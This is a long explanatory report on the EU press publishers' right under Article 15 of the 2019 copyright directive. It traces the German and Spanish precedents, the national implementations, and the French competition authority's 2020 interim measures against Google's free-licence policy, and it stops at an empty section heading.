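# The press publishers' right against Google: what its enforcement teaches AI regulators

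## What is the press publishers' right?

The press publishers' right lets newspapers, magazines and news websites authorise or forbid the reuse of their publications by platforms, meaning commercial online services such as search engines, news aggregators and social networks. The European Union created it in April 2019, in Article 15 of a copyright directive. Member states must transpose a directive, meaning pass national laws that put it into effect, and France was the first to do so, in July 2019. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (the Autorité), fined Google 500 million euros in July 2021 and 250 million in March 2024 over its dealings with publishers. The French senator Laugier (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de la culture*, credits the Autorité with most of the law's practical effect.

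Those 750 million euros raise the question of what a regulator can do when the people a rule protects depend on the company it binds and cannot risk a dispute with it. French publishers had a clear right on paper, and the law required platforms to give them the figures they needed to price it. The European Commission may face the same difficulty as it supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products.

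### What Article 15 grants

*Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gives the right to press publishers with their seat or principal place of business in the European Union, including news agencies when they publish press publications. A press publication is a collection made up mainly of journalistic writing, but it can also include photographs and videos. It must belong to a periodical or regularly updated title, inform the general public about news or other topics, and appear under a publisher's editorial responsibility and control. Daily papers, magazines and news websites qualify, but scientific journals and blogs without such editorial control do not.

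Publishers can invoke the right only against "information society service providers", the EU's term for businesses that offer a service at a distance, by electronic means, at the user's individual request and normally for payment. The relevant providers here are platforms. Article 15 does not apply to readers who share an article privately or without commercial purpose.

The right covers reproduction (copying) and making available to the public, which means putting material where people can reach it at a place and time they choose. The directive takes both acts from older copyright law. A search engine that copies a paragraph from a newspaper's site and displays it under a link does both.

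The right lasts two years, counted from 1 January of the year after publication, so an article published in March 2024 is protected until the end of 2026. The right does not cover anything first published before 6 June 2019. The term is short compared with copyright, which suits news because it loses most of its value within days.

Anyone may link to an article or report the facts in it without the publisher's permission. The usual exceptions to copyright apply, including quotation for criticism or review. So does an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material, unless the publisher has expressly reserved that use (an opt-out). Platforms may also use "individual words or very short extracts" of a publication. Much of the money depends on how that phrase is interpreted, because search engines typically show a headline with a sentence or two below it,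 known as a snippet. The EU legislators set no word limit. They added only, in the directive's preamble, that the exemption should not be interpreted so broadly that the right loses its effect.

Journalists and photographers keep whatever copyright they have in their own work, and a publisher cannot use the new right against them. They are also entitled to an "appropriate share" of what publishers receive from platforms, though the directive does not set a percentage.

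### A right to refuse, or a claim to be paid

The press publishers' right is a neighbouring or related right, which the law gives to people who help bring works to the public without being their authors. Performers and record producers have held such rights for much longer. Article 15 grants an exclusive right, so its holder decides beforehand whether a use may take place. A platform that copies without permission therefore breaks the law even if it is willing to pay. With a claim to payment, anyone may use the material and the holder can only charge for it.

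In May 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on that distinction in Meta's case against AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law* (Rosati, 2026) quotes the central passage, which says that member states may not replace the exclusive right "with a mere right to compensation". The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) allows a national law to promise publishers fair remuneration, but only as payment for their permission. Publishers must remain free to refuse permission or to give it for free, and a platform that doesn't use press content owes nothing.

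The freedom to license for nothing suits publishers who mainly want readers, but it also lets a powerful platform pressure publishers into granting free licences. An unwaivable claim to payment prevents this. Before 2019, Germany had tried an exclusive right and Spain an unwaivable claim.

### Germany, 2013

The German law, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VG Media v Google* (2019), took effect on 1 August 2013. It gave newspaper and magazine publishers an exclusive right against search engines and similar services for one year after publication. Single words and very short excerpts were again exempt, and authors were entitled to an equitable share of the proceeds.

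Google declined to pay. According to Wolters Kluwer's *VG Media/Google*, Google first threatened to remove publishers from its results, and later to strip their entries of snippets and thumbnail images, unless they let it use the material for free. VG Media, a collecting society that managed the right on behalf of many publishers, sued in the summer of 2014. On 23 October, Google stopped showing snippets for VG Media's publishers, Nieman Lab reported. The publishers soon granted Google a free licence to get the snippets back. Axel Springer, one of Europe's largest publishers, announced on 5 November that it too had given in, after visits to its sites from Google fell by 40 percent and visits from Google News by 80 percent. VG Media called Google's conduct "extortion", according to DW.

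The economists Calzada and Gil measured a much smaller loss in *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2016). Axel Springer's titles lost 7 percent of their total daily visits and 10 percent of their visits from search engines, while the outlets that had held out, taken together, showed no significant drop. Part of the gap arises because a fall in visits from Google is a much smaller fall in total visits. That does not explain the difference between 40 percent and 10 percent in search traffic, but Axel Springer had campaigned for the law and had reason to emphasize Google's power. Even the smaller loss was enough to make Axel Springer give in, which Calzada and Gil attribute largely to rivalry. Competitors that had accepted Google's terms kept their full snippets, and some of Axel Springer's best-known papers fell in the national rankings.

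VG Media also complained to the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, without success. Bundeskartellamt (2015) accepted that Google had an objective reason for shortening the entries, since it risked a claim for damages by showing more while the scope of the law was unclear. The authority did warn that removing publishers from the results altogether could break competition law. A Berlin court also found no abuse. The dispute over unpaid fees continued until 12 September 2019, when the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-299/17* (2019) ended the German right on procedural grounds. Governments had to send the Commission drafts of any rule aimed specifically at online services. Germany had not done so, and German courts therefore had to disregard the provision. The Commission itself had thought notification unnecessary.

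### Spain, 2014

In Spain, by contrast, BOE's *Ley 21/2014* (2014), in force from 1 January 2015, let news aggregators show short fragments of articles without permission. In exchange, publishers had a right to equitable compensation that they could not waive, as Clifford Chance's *Reforma de la Ley de Propiedad Intelectual* (2015) sets out. Spain's competition authority, CNMC (2014), objected that the clause had been added to the bill only after the authority had reviewed the draft.

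Spain made payment compulsory, Calzada and Gil explain, because if publishers could waive the fee, some would strike their own deals with Google and leave their rivals at a disadvantage, much as happened in Germany. Google responded by closing Google News in Spain on 16 December 2014, two weeks before the law took effect. eWeek's *Google to Shut Down Google News in Spain Over New Copyright Fees* quotes a blog post by Google's head of news, Richard Gingras, who wrote that the service carried no advertising and that the new approach was "simply not sustainable". Several small Spanish aggregators also shut down. Google did not announce its return until 2021.

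Calzada and Gil compared Spanish news sites before and after the closure with French ones, where nothing had changed. Visits to the Spanish sites fell by 11 percent relative to the French sites. Sports papers lost the most, while business papers showed no significant loss. Publishers who had lobbied for the fee soon urged the government to reach a settlement with Google.

### What each side has if talks fail

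In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is what it is left with if it reaches no agreement. In Germany, a publisher's outside option was to appear in search results as a bare headline among rivals with pictures and text, while Google's was a search engine with slightly poorer entries for some newspapers. Spanish law stopped individual publishers from giving in, but Google could still close a service that earned no advertising income of its own. Neither law changed the fact that publishers needed Google's traffic more than Google needed any one of them.

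Publishers also knew little about how much their content was worth to the platforms. Only the platform knows how often users see a snippet, how many click on it, and what income follows. Economists call this information asymmetry, where one side holds facts that both need to negotiate or check compliance. The Court of Justice said this puts publishers in a weaker position when they bargain over remuneration, and accepted for that reason that a state may force platforms to disclose the data.

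### The argument over a European right

The Commission proposed an EU-wide right in 2016, when the German and Spanish results were already known. According to the directive's preamble, a free and pluralist press is essential to democracy, aggregators and media monitoring services had built businesses partly on reusing press articles, and publishers had trouble getting licence fees from them. This was partly because publishers commonly relied on rights that authors had transferred to them by contract, which made licensing and enforcement against online services "complex and inefficient". With a right of their own, publishers would no longer need to rely on those transfers. Supporters could add that the press was losing income. Laugier puts the advertising revenue of the French press at 3.1 billion euros in 2012 and 1.6 billion in 2025.

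Critics answered that the German experiment had already failed. Communia's *More evidence from Germany* (2015), from a group that campaigns against extensions of copyright, described the Bundeskartellamt's refusal to act as another setback for publishers trying to make money from the German right. *Ancillary Copyright for Publishers*, from the German digital industry association Bitkom, listed small search engines and news services that had cut back or closed because they could not tell what the law allowed. Bitkom speaks for an industry with an interest in free use, but the complaint is plausible because a one-person blog aggregator, unlike Google, could not wait for the courts to clarify the law.

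The most fundamental academic objection was that aggregators may not cause the harm the right was supposed to repair. Some people read the snippet and stop there, but others click through to articles they would never have found. Calzada and Gil, like the earlier studies of American and French users that they review, found that aggregators brought newspapers more visits on balance. When Google News closed in Spain, direct visits to Spanish newspapers fell by 14 percent, whereas they should have risen if it had been taking readers. On this evidence, a fee for snippets charges the aggregator for a service it provides to the publisher.

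Supporters of the right can accept these numbers and still reject the conclusion drawn from them. The studies measure visits, not revenue, and a gain in visits does not settle how platforms and publishers should divide what a platform earns from showing press content. The preamble justifies the right by the economic value of the use and the recovery of publishers' investment, and neither depends on proof that newspapers lose readers. The evidence does show that publishers are worse off outside Google News than in it, which is why they are in no position to hold out for payment.

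Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the Italian law describes the dispute as one of the most intense of the legislative process. Parliament and the member states still reached a deal in February 2019, and the directive became law in April. It gave publishers a longer term of protection than German law had and, as EU law, avoided the notification requirement that Germany had failed to meet. But a dominant search engine could still ask publishers for a free licence, the point that had decided the German dispute. Wolters Kluwer's account of the VG Media case warned of this after the Court had ruled, when Google was reportedly already refusing to pay in France.

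### Where competition law comes in

Publishers who could not use the right on their own turned to competition law, which allows a firm to hold a dominant position but not to abuse it. A firm is dominant when it has enough market power to largely ignore its competitors and customers, and abuse includes imposing unfair terms on those who have no real alternative. Lawyers who thought Google had abused its position in Germany argued that demanding free licences defeated the purpose of the legislation, which was to give publishers a new source of income.

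Proving abuse can take years, and a newspaper may not be able to wait that long. A competition authority can therefore order interim measures, which bind the company before any final decision, if it sees a risk of serious and immediate harm. The company may also offer commitments, which are promises about its future conduct. These become binding once the authority accepts them and closes the case. Compliance is often checked by a monitoring trustee, an independent firm that reports to the authority but is paid by the company it monitors.

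A company that disobeys an order or breaks a commitment risks a fine. But a fine punishes past conduct, and a company may find it cheaper to pay than to comply. A periodic penalty grows each day the company disobeys the order. In early 2026 a French court set a penalty of 30,000 euros a day, for up to a year, if the social network X failed to give the publishers of Le Monde and Le Figaro the data they needed to value their right.

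Germany's competition authority had reviewed Google's demand for free licences but did not act against it. When Google made a similar request to French publishers in 2019, the Autorité intervened, and The IPKat's *First CJEU referral on press publishers’ related right (Italian-style)* (2023) attributes the different outcome to the Autorité's "decisive input".

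## Why does the right differ from country to country?

An EU directive sets the result that member states must reach but lets them choose the means, so Article 15 has been implemented through 27 national laws. The states have little freedom over the right itself. *Transposition of press publisher's rights into national law*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes Article 15 as maximum harmonisation, which means that a state may neither widen nor narrow what the right covers. But the directive contains almost nothing on procedure: it does not oblige platforms to negotiate, sets no deadline for talks and gives no authority the power to end a deadlock.

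Freshfields found that most states copied Article 15 almost word for word. In those countries, if a publisher's talks with Google fail, it can go to the ordinary courts or give up. Elsewhere it can turn to an arbitration board, as in Germany, a competition authority, as in France from 2019, or a sector regulator, such as AGCOM in Italy. These arrangements matter more to a publisher than small differences in the wording of the right, because they determine how long a platform can put off paying and who has to prove what.

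### A slow transposition

Member states had until 7 June 2021 to pass their laws, and some were late, as CMS's *Is the EU's copyright legislation fit for purpose in the AI context?* (2026) notes. That July, the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 23 member states, including France, which had introduced the press publishers' right early but not the rest of the directive. COMMUNIA's *Comparative Report on the National Implementations of Articles 15 & 17 CDSMD* refers to a 2022 study of all 11 states that had by then transposed both the press publishers' right and the directive's rules for video and content-sharing platforms. In February 2023 the Commission took Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Latvia, Poland and Portugal to the Court of Justice. Poland was the last to finish, with a law that took effect in September 2024.

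The delay hurt publishers, because a private company owes nothing under a directive that a state has not yet transposed. French publishers could invoke the right five years before Polish ones. The right lasts only two years from the January after publication, so the term for everything Polish papers published before 2022 had already expired when the Polish law took effect.

Even governments that followed the directive's article closely did not always copy all its limits. COMMUNIA counted 22 states that exempt private and non-commercial uses by individuals, as the directive requires. Belgium, Czechia and France left the exemption out, and Portugal added the conditions that users have lawful access to the publication and are exercising their right to be informed. In *The Post-DSM Copyright Report*, also published by COMMUNIA, Nobre (2026) found that some states apply none of their ordinary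 copyright exceptions to the press publishers' right, which gives newspapers broader protection than other rightholders. Nobre compared the texts of the laws, not how courts apply them, and worked partly from machine translations, without systematic checks by national experts.

The missing exemption changes little for someone who shares an article with friends, since the right binds only platforms. Corint Media's *Beteiligung zum Fragebogen der EU-Kommission* (2026), a submission to the Commission by the German society that collects fees for publishers and broadcasters, calls the exemption merely declaratory for that reason. It complains that platforms use the exemption to argue that they need no licence for articles their users post. The differences in the exemptions therefore mainly affect social networks, where users supply most of the material.

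### Germany: a collecting society and an arbitration board

Germany met the 2021 deadline with a law close to the directive's text. Press publishers could use the country's existing system for pricing copyright licences. Many entrusted their right to Corint Media, the successor to VG Media, which had fought Google over the 2013 law.

A German collecting society publishes a tariff and must grant a license on reasonable terms to anyone who asks. A publisher that joins therefore gives up the power to refuse a particular platform, but it bargains together with its competitors, which removes some of the pressure that broke the publishers' unity in 2014. If a platform rejects the tariff, the dispute must go to an arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office before either side can sue over the amount. The board proposes a settlement, which either side may refuse.

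The procedure is slow. According to Corint Media's *Prüfungsbericht*, the auditors' report on its 2025 accounts, the society's cases against Google and Microsoft have been before the board since the summer of 2022. The board held hearings in October and November 2024, and the parties filed further briefs in 2025, including new studies by Corint Media on how much press content the two companies' services use. The society expected the board's proposals before the summer break of 2026. In May 2026, heise online's *ECJ ruling on ancillary copyright* still described the main dispute as open and noted that the German courts would take over if the parties found no lasting solution.

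Meanwhile the platforms make interim payments that the board proposed. Microsoft accepted them for its search engine Bing in 2022 and Google in 2023, according to slides published by GRUR, the German association for intellectual property law. PYMNTS's *Google Agrees to Pay German Publishers Annually for News Content* (2023) put Google's payment at 3.2 million euros a year. Corint Media expects the board to propose a price clearly above these payments. Until a higher price is binding, Google can keep paying the smaller amount.

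Publishers may not have received Google's interim payments yet. Corint Media took in 52.9 million euros in 2025, including 3.2 million from users who paid under reservation. That is almost exactly what Google pays each year, so the money is probably Google's. The society leaves payments made under reservation out of the income it can distribute. After costs, it had 43.9 million euros to distribute, of which about 1.1 million was for publishers. The rest was for broadcasters, whose cable fees make up most of the society's business.

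The GRUR slides also cite the licence that Ecosia, a small Berlin search engine, took from Corint Media in 2022 as evidence that platforms without market power behave differently. One licence is weak support for that, since a small search engine would also have had a small bill.

Google has also dealt with individual publishers outside the society. It offers them contracts for "Extended News Previews", its name for snippets longer than those it considers free. Google reported signing such contracts for more than 400 German publications. Corint Media complains that Google still denies using press content in its search results in any way that requires a licence, and describes the contracts as a precaution. Google relies on the directive's exemption for "very short extracts", whose length no legislator fixed. Until a court sets a length, Google can pay small sums without conceding that it owes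 anything.

### The Federal Cartel Office and Google News Showcase

Corint Media also complained to the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's Federal Cartel Office, about Google News Showcase, a service in which Google pays publishers to fill panels in its news products with stories they choose. The society feared that Google would use these payments to draw publishers away from the collective claim. According to Corint Media's press release *Bundeskartellamt*, Google had originally intended to link Showcase to its search engine. Publishers might then have felt they had to take part to avoid falling behind in the results.

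The German competition authority opened a case in June 2021 (Bundeskartellamt, *Google News Showcase*, 2022). It had stronger powers than in 2015, when it declined to act against Google's demand for free licences. Since early 2021, Section 19a of the German competition act has allowed it to place very large digital companies under extended control and then prohibit certain kinds of conduct without a full abuse case. It placed Google's parent company, Alphabet, under this control in December 2021.

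Google offered changes, and the Bundeskartellamt (2022) closed the case that December. Google dropped its plan to show Showcase panels in general search results. Joining Showcase still does not affect a publisher's ranking, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Improvements for publishers using Google News Showcase*, and Google changed its contracts so that publishers who join can still assert the press publishers' right. The case took a year and a half, compared with more than four years for the arbitration. It protected publishers' freedom to bargain but did not set a price.

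### Belgium: a regulator under challenge

Belgium's law of 19 June 2022 requires platforms and publishers to negotiate in good faith. Platforms must also give publishers current, relevant and complete information on how they exploit press publications. If the two sides have not agreed after four months, either may ask the telecoms and postal regulator, IBPT, to set the payment. The law resembles Italy's and drew a similar challenge. Subsidiaries of Google and Meta asked the Constitutional Court to annul it. So did Spotify, the streaming service Streamz and several record companies, which object to other parts of the law.

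In September 2024 Belgium's Constitutional Court sent 13 questions to the Court of Justice, which heard the case in July 2026. The Court's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) summarises the opinion that Maciej Szpunar, one of its independent advisers, delivered on 19 November. Szpunar would uphold the press rules in principle. In his view, a state may have an authority supervise the talks and may make platforms hand over data, as long as the data are limited to what the calculation requires and publishers keep them confidential. As in the Court's May ruling on Italy, Meta v AGCOM, publishers remain free to refuse, and neither side can be forced to sign a contract.

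Szpunar also wrote that the press publishers' right does not apply when a newspaper posts its own article on Facebook, because the publisher has put the article there itself. The right does apply when a platform takes an article from the newspaper's website and reuses it, even though anyone can already read the article online. His opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule. The Belgian law has been under challenge for most of its existence.

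### Spain, Denmark and Czechia

Spain once gave press publishers a claim to payment that they could not waive, which led Google to close its news service there. A law of November 2021 replaced that claim with an exclusive right that publishers may license themselves or through a collecting society, and Google News reopened in Spain in June 2022. After Spanish publishers complained about the terms they were getting, the competition authority, CNMC, opened a case against Google in March 2023. Like France, Spain needed competition law to deal with the pressure that came with the freer right.

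Almost all Danish publishers joined a single organisation, DPCMO, which negotiates with the platforms on their behalf. Danish copyright law also has extended collective licensing, under which an agreement with a representative organisation covers rightholders who have not joined it unless they object. A platform that deals with nearly the whole national press at once cannot easily play one paper off against another. German publishers have avoided this model. Corint Media told the Commission that its members prefer to decide for themselves whether and how to license, and do not want to have to object to stay out. The drawback is that Google remains free to sign with German titles individually.

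In Czechia, the Ministry of Culture can set the payment when talks fail. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Comparative Report on the National Implementations of Articles 15 & 17 CDSMD*, Czech law also omits the directive's exemption for private users and its clause that keeps the new right from covering works whose own protection has expired. Croatia also left out the second clause.

### The systems compared

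The table describes the German, Belgian, Italian and French systems, drawing on Freshfields, Di Giorgi (2026), *Meta v. AGCOM* and Laugier. Its entries for the 2026 French law are based on the bill as the National Assembly passed it that March.

| System | Data duty | Bar on reducing visibility during talks | Who can set the price | Maximum fine specific to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, towards the collecting society | No | Arbitration board proposes, courts decide | None |
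| Belgium | Yes | No | Telecoms regulator IBPT, after four months | None |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | AGCOM, after one month | 1% of annual turnover |
| France, law of 2019 | Yes | No | Courts only | None |
| France, law of 2026 | Yes, within 30 days | Yes | Arcom, after three months | 1% of worldwide turnover |

All five systems give publishers some claim to data, but they differ in what happens to a platform that withholds it. The French law of 2019 required platforms to supply everything needed to value the right, but set no fine for refusing. The Autorité instead fined Google under competition law, which applies only to dominant firms and would not have covered a smaller platform that behaved the same way.

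### One article in two countries

Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google Ireland in a Budapest court over its chatbot Gemini's use of the publisher's articles to answer users' questions. The Hungarian court referred the case to the Court of Justice. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, issued two weeks before his Belgian opinion, Szpunar (2026) thought it reasonable to presume that the chatbot had drawn on Like Company's articles. But he considered the court's questions about the training of Google's models inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained them on those articles.

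Copyright applies country by country, so if Google shows the same article to readers in Brussels, Belgian law governs that use. In an ordinary lawsuit, a publisher has to show what the platform did with its work, and the evidence is on the platform's computers. In Belgium, without first winning a lawsuit, Like Company could demand information about the use of its articles and, after four months without agreement, ask IBPT to set a price. The procedure only sets a price for uses that the publisher permits, so if Like Company wanted Google to stop, it would have to go to court in Belgium as well.

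### Experiment or fragmentation?

The law firm Freshfields objects to the additional rules, arguing that a duty to license that publishers can enforce is foreign to copyright law and that platforms now face different obligations in each country, which the EU wanted to avoid for online services. It also asks whether Italy and Belgium should have notified the Commission of their draft rules. Germany's failure to do so voided its 2013 law. The academic article *When harmonization leads to fragmentation* treats Italy as the clearest example of what follows when a directive harmonises a right imperfectly. It criticises the extent of AGCOM's role in the negotiations and predicts years of disputes over interpretation.

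Publishers also dislike the variety, but they disagree with platforms about what uniform rules should require. The trade association News Media Europe asked for a single European framework that would make every platform share data on its use of press content and the revenue from it, with binding arbitration if talks ran past a deadline. Platforms would be content with uniform rules that contained none of this.

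The argument for letting countries differ is that a right achieves little without institutions to support it, and that no one knew in 2019 which institutions would work. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The meek shall inherit the earth* (2026) describes the ruling on Italy as recognition that exclusive rights need such institutional guarantees. Di Giorgi, who writes from AGCOM and so has an interest in its success, stresses the broad discretion that the Court left to member states. In the French legislature, Laugier's report recommended a regulator with powers close to AGCOM's and relied on the Court's approval of the Italian rules to show that France could safely follow Italy.

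The results of the national systems are hard to compare, though. Laugier notes that publishers and platforms in France do not disclose what they receive or pay, and arbitration in Germany has yet to set a price. Legislators can compare how long the procedures take and how often platforms challenge them in court, but they cannot easily tell which one gets publishers a fairer price. Countries also differ in the size and language of their press, so a low payment in one does not prove that its procedure is worse.

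The Commission's review of the directive may supply some of the missing evidence. The Commission opened a call for evidence in May 2026. In July, its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) reported that the review was still in preparation and would examine how far the right had helped publishers license their content and obtain appropriate payment. Verian's *DSM Directive Survey* asks press publishers how satisfactory their negotiations have been since their country transposed Article 15. The answers could allow a comparison of countries, though publishers who want stronger rules have a reason to report that talks went badly.

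The Commission is also planning new copyright legislation, separately from the review. Hellenic Copyright Organization's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform of European* (2026) expects a possible proposal in 2027. The press publishers' right seems to have a low priority in that work. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported that the Commission's consultation of 29 September covers the use of protected content in AI, the piracy of live events, scientific research and payments to musicians. A common European procedure for press payments is not among these topics.

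## How did Google respond to the French law?

France passed its law on the press publishers' right on 24 July 2019, three months after the directive and almost two years before its deadline. A group of senators had introduced the bill in September 2018, while the directive was still being negotiated. They argued that newspapers and news agencies lost money every day that platforms used their work for free. The right took effect on 24 October 2019.

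The law bases payment on the platform's direct and indirect revenue from using publishers' content, and requires platforms to give publishers the information needed to calculate the payment. It exempts very short extracts, as the directive does, unless an extract replaces the article or removes the reader's need to open it.

### The free-licence policy

On 25 September 2019 Google announced on its blog that it would stop showing previews of European press publishers' content in France unless a publisher asked for them. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 20-MC-01 du 9 avril 2020* (2020) explains that a publisher could ask by adding tags, short pieces of code that Google's software reads, to its web pages. One tag set the maximum length of a text extract, where 0 meant no text and −1 meant any length. Two others covered photographs and video previews.

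Google told publishers that it did not pay for links or previews in its search results, because results should depend on relevance and quality, not commercial deals. A publisher that switched previews on therefore gave Google a free licence. There was no tag for headlines, and Google kept showing them without asking because it considered them covered by the exemption for very short extracts.

Isabelle de Silva, the Autorité's president, later told the Assemblée nationale that a very large majority of publishers had consented within days. By 24 October, 28 of the 30 most visited French news sites had added the tags. In December, APIG, the alliance of general news publishers, found the tags on 123 of 199 sites, and most of those without them belonged to regional weeklies that had barely moved online. In Google's sample of 200 publishers, those that had consented received at least 90 percent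 of the traffic Google sent. Many publishers also wrote to Google that they had not given up their claim to payment, but the letters led to no talks.

Google gained wider rights to display publishers' content than it had before the law. According to a Mind Media study, 86.6 percent of consenting sites set no limit on the length of text extracts, 87.1 percent allowed full-size photographs, and 78.7 percent allowed video previews of any length. Before October 2019, Google had kept text extracts to roughly 300 characters, according to the French culture ministry. Google replied that publishers who set no limit trusted it to pick the length that would bring them the most clicks, and that it did not use the tag to offer whole articles on its own pages.

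### What it cost to refuse

Publishers that refused, even for a few days, reported large drops in traffic. La Voix du Nord, a regional daily, said its traffic from Google fell by 33 percent between 24 and 27 October. The La Dépêche group reported a drop of more than 50 percent in visits from search engines on 24 October. Tests by Le Figaro suggested that a link without a photograph or description drew about half as many clicks, which could have reduced the site's audience by a quarter.

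News Corp could refuse for longer because France matters little to its business. From 24 October to early December, its British tabloid The Sun had 43 percent fewer clicks, but only 8 percent fewer page views and 9 percent fewer French users.

These figures come from the publishers, who had an interest in winning their complaint, and most cover only a few days. Google's internal study, *Snippet Experiment*, estimated a much smaller effect, with snippets adding about 7 percent to the traffic that Google sends to news sites. But Google gave the Autorité neither the data nor the code behind the study, so nobody outside Google could check it.

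Even a modest loss of traffic is hard to accept when competitors have kept their previews, as the German dispute had shown. Google acknowledged that a lower click rate can indirectly hurt a page's ranking. By its figures, the first result gets 20 to 30 percent of clicks and the fourth less than 5 percent. The culture ministry compared the publishers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The comparison is imperfect because the Autorité thought that publishers would also lose traffic if they all refused, as Spanish papers had when Google News closed.

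### Why copyright law gave no quick remedy

Google had removed the extracts of publishers that refused to license them and had a licence from the others, so neither group had an infringement claim over text extracts or photographs. A publisher could withdraw its consent at any time, but Google would then show only a bare link to its articles.

Google may have broken the law itself by showing headlines without permission and by not giving publishers the information the law entitled them to. But nobody knew whether a headline counted as a very short extract, and a court case on the question could have run for years while the two-year term of protection for each article ran down. The law set no fine for failing to supply the information. Even if publishers had won on both points, neither the directive nor the French law would have obliged Google to offer them a price.

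A competition case depended on whether Google could have obtained these terms without its dominance in search, and did not require proof that Google had infringed the publishers' right. The magazine publishers' union, SEPM, complained to the Autorité on 15 November 2019, and APIG and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) followed on 19 November. *Innovative regulatory tools against the GAFAs*, by the law firm Hausfeld, notes that SEPM and APIG represent the vast majority of French press publishers. AFP's particular grievance was that its photographs reach Google mainly through the newspapers that buy them, so it depended on its customers' decisions.

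All three complainants asked for interim measures, which required them to show only that Google's conduct was likely to be an abuse and was causing serious and immediate harm. The Autorité held its hearing on 5 March 2020 and issued Decision 20-MC-01 on 9 April, less than five months after the first complaint.

### The theory of abuse

The Autorité started from Google's share of general searches in France, which was about 90 percent at the end of 2019. Data from 32 press titles showed that search engines supplied between 26 and 90 percent of their visits from other sites, two-thirds on average, and almost all of that came from Google. Google's own study put its share of newspapers' total traffic at 31.5 percent, but the study left out searches that included a newspaper's name, and its sample contained sites that were not press publishers, such as one about visas for Algeria. Even on Google's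 figures, social networks brought in only 12.6 percent, so publishers had nowhere else to find the same readers.

The Autorité then found that the free-licence policy was likely to be abusive on three separate grounds:

- **Unfair trading terms.** Google had given publishers a month's notice that the existing arrangement would end, together with an offer to continue it at a price of zero and without discussion. The Autorité considered this unreasonable, because Google benefited from press content and the law was meant to pass part of that benefit to publishers.
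- **Discrimination.** EU law forbids treating different cases alike as well as treating like cases differently. The French law lists criteria, such as a publisher's investment, that would lead to different payments for different publishers. Google applied the same zero to all of them.
- **Circumvention of the law.** A dominant firm can commit an abuse without formally breaking a law if it defeats the law's purpose with no objective justification. The Autorité relied here on the EU Court of Justice's 2012 judgment against the drug company AstraZeneca. French law lets a publisher license its content for free, and Google had turned that option into a general rule. The Autorité also counted the missing information and the unlicensed headlines under this ground.

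On the third ground, the Autorité accepted that a free licence might be legal under the French law. It considered Google's suspect because a dominant firm had left publishers with no realistic alternative.

### Google's defence

Google argued that it had complied with the law and its aims, since it no longer showed extracts without permission and had given publishers better control over them. It read the directive as creating a right to forbid a use, but not a right to be paid, let alone to make someone buy a licence. Google said it had no demand for paid snippets and that the complainants wanted to force it both to display them and to pay for them.

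The Court of Justice later confirmed that a platform owes nothing if it uses no press content. But Google had used press content since its search engine started in 1998, and the Autorité cited that history when it rejected the claim that Google was being made to buy something it did not want.

Google's argument about traffic was harder to dismiss. It said that snippets send readers to articles rather than replace them, and that publishers earn money from these visits through advertising and subscriptions. It cited the studies of lost visits in Germany and Spain. Google added that news-related searches made up at most 3 percent of all searches and that advertising beside them brought in almost nothing. On this view, publishers already received something of value for their extracts, while Google received nothing for showing them.

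The Autorité replied that the French parliament had decided to change how platforms and publishers share the value of news, and that a competition authority could not reopen that choice. It also argued that the studies supported the complainants' case, because if publishers lose readers they cannot find elsewhere, they are in no position to refuse Google's terms. The Autorité then listed several ways Google gains indirectly from news. News draws people to the search engine, where they make other searches and leave data behind, and Google takes a commission on much of the advertising on publishers' own sites. Microsoft, which runs the rival search engine Bing, described similar benefits from showing press content.

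This reply is stronger on the law than on the economics. The Autorité showed that Google gained something from press content but did not measure how much, and the amount has been disputed ever since.

Google said that it never pays to include content in its results, because payment would undermine their neutrality. AFP produced contracts that showed otherwise. AFP had sued Google in 2005, and in 2007 Google agreed to pay a fixed sum and a share of advertising revenue for AFP's text extracts and thumbnail images. The two signed a similar three-year contract in 2010. Google also defended its policy as a cautious response to an unclear law, a defense the Bundeskartellamt had accepted in 2015. The Autorité noted that the German authority had based its conclusion on German law at the time and had said that a change in the law might alter it.

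### The seven injunctions

The Autorité ordered Google to do the following until it reached a final decision:

1. Negotiate in good faith with any publisher, news agency or collecting society that asks, on the basis of transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, over payment for all use since 24 October 2019.
2. Give publishers and agencies the information that the law requires.
3. Keep displaying their content during the talks in the way they have chosen, including the content of publishers that had so far refused permission.
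4. Conduct the talks within three months of the request.
5. Make sure that neither the talks nor their outcome affect how Google indexes, ranks or presents the content.
6. Make sure that the talks do not affect its other business with publishers and agencies.
7. Report to the Autorité four weeks after the first talks begin, and then every month.

Google had to end the talks with an actual offer, though the offer could be zero if the law's criteria justified it. Publishers could still grant a free licence or decline to negotiate. The third and fifth injunctions were meant to change the publishers' outside option by letting a newspaper ask for money without losing its previews in the meantime. The sixth was meant to stop Google from recovering its payments through other services or requiring publishers to take those services as part of the deal.

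APIG and AFP had also asked for an independent trustee to supervise the talks. The Autorité did not appoint one. It relied on Google's reports and could bring in outside technical experts. It also did not name anyone to set a price if the two sides could not agree.

Google appealed the order, but on 8 October 2020 the Paris Court of Appeal rejected all of its arguments and made only one change, adding a sentence to the fifth injunction. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 21-D-17 of July 12, 2021* (2021), the new sentence allows Google to improve its services and introduce new ones, as long as this does not directly or indirectly harm the interests of the publishers and agencies in the talks. Agence Europe's *Neighbouring rights* reported that the court also ordered Google to pay 20,000 euros to each of the three complainants. Google said it had appealed "to get legal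 clarity on some parts of the order" and did not take the case further.

### How Showcase absorbed the talks

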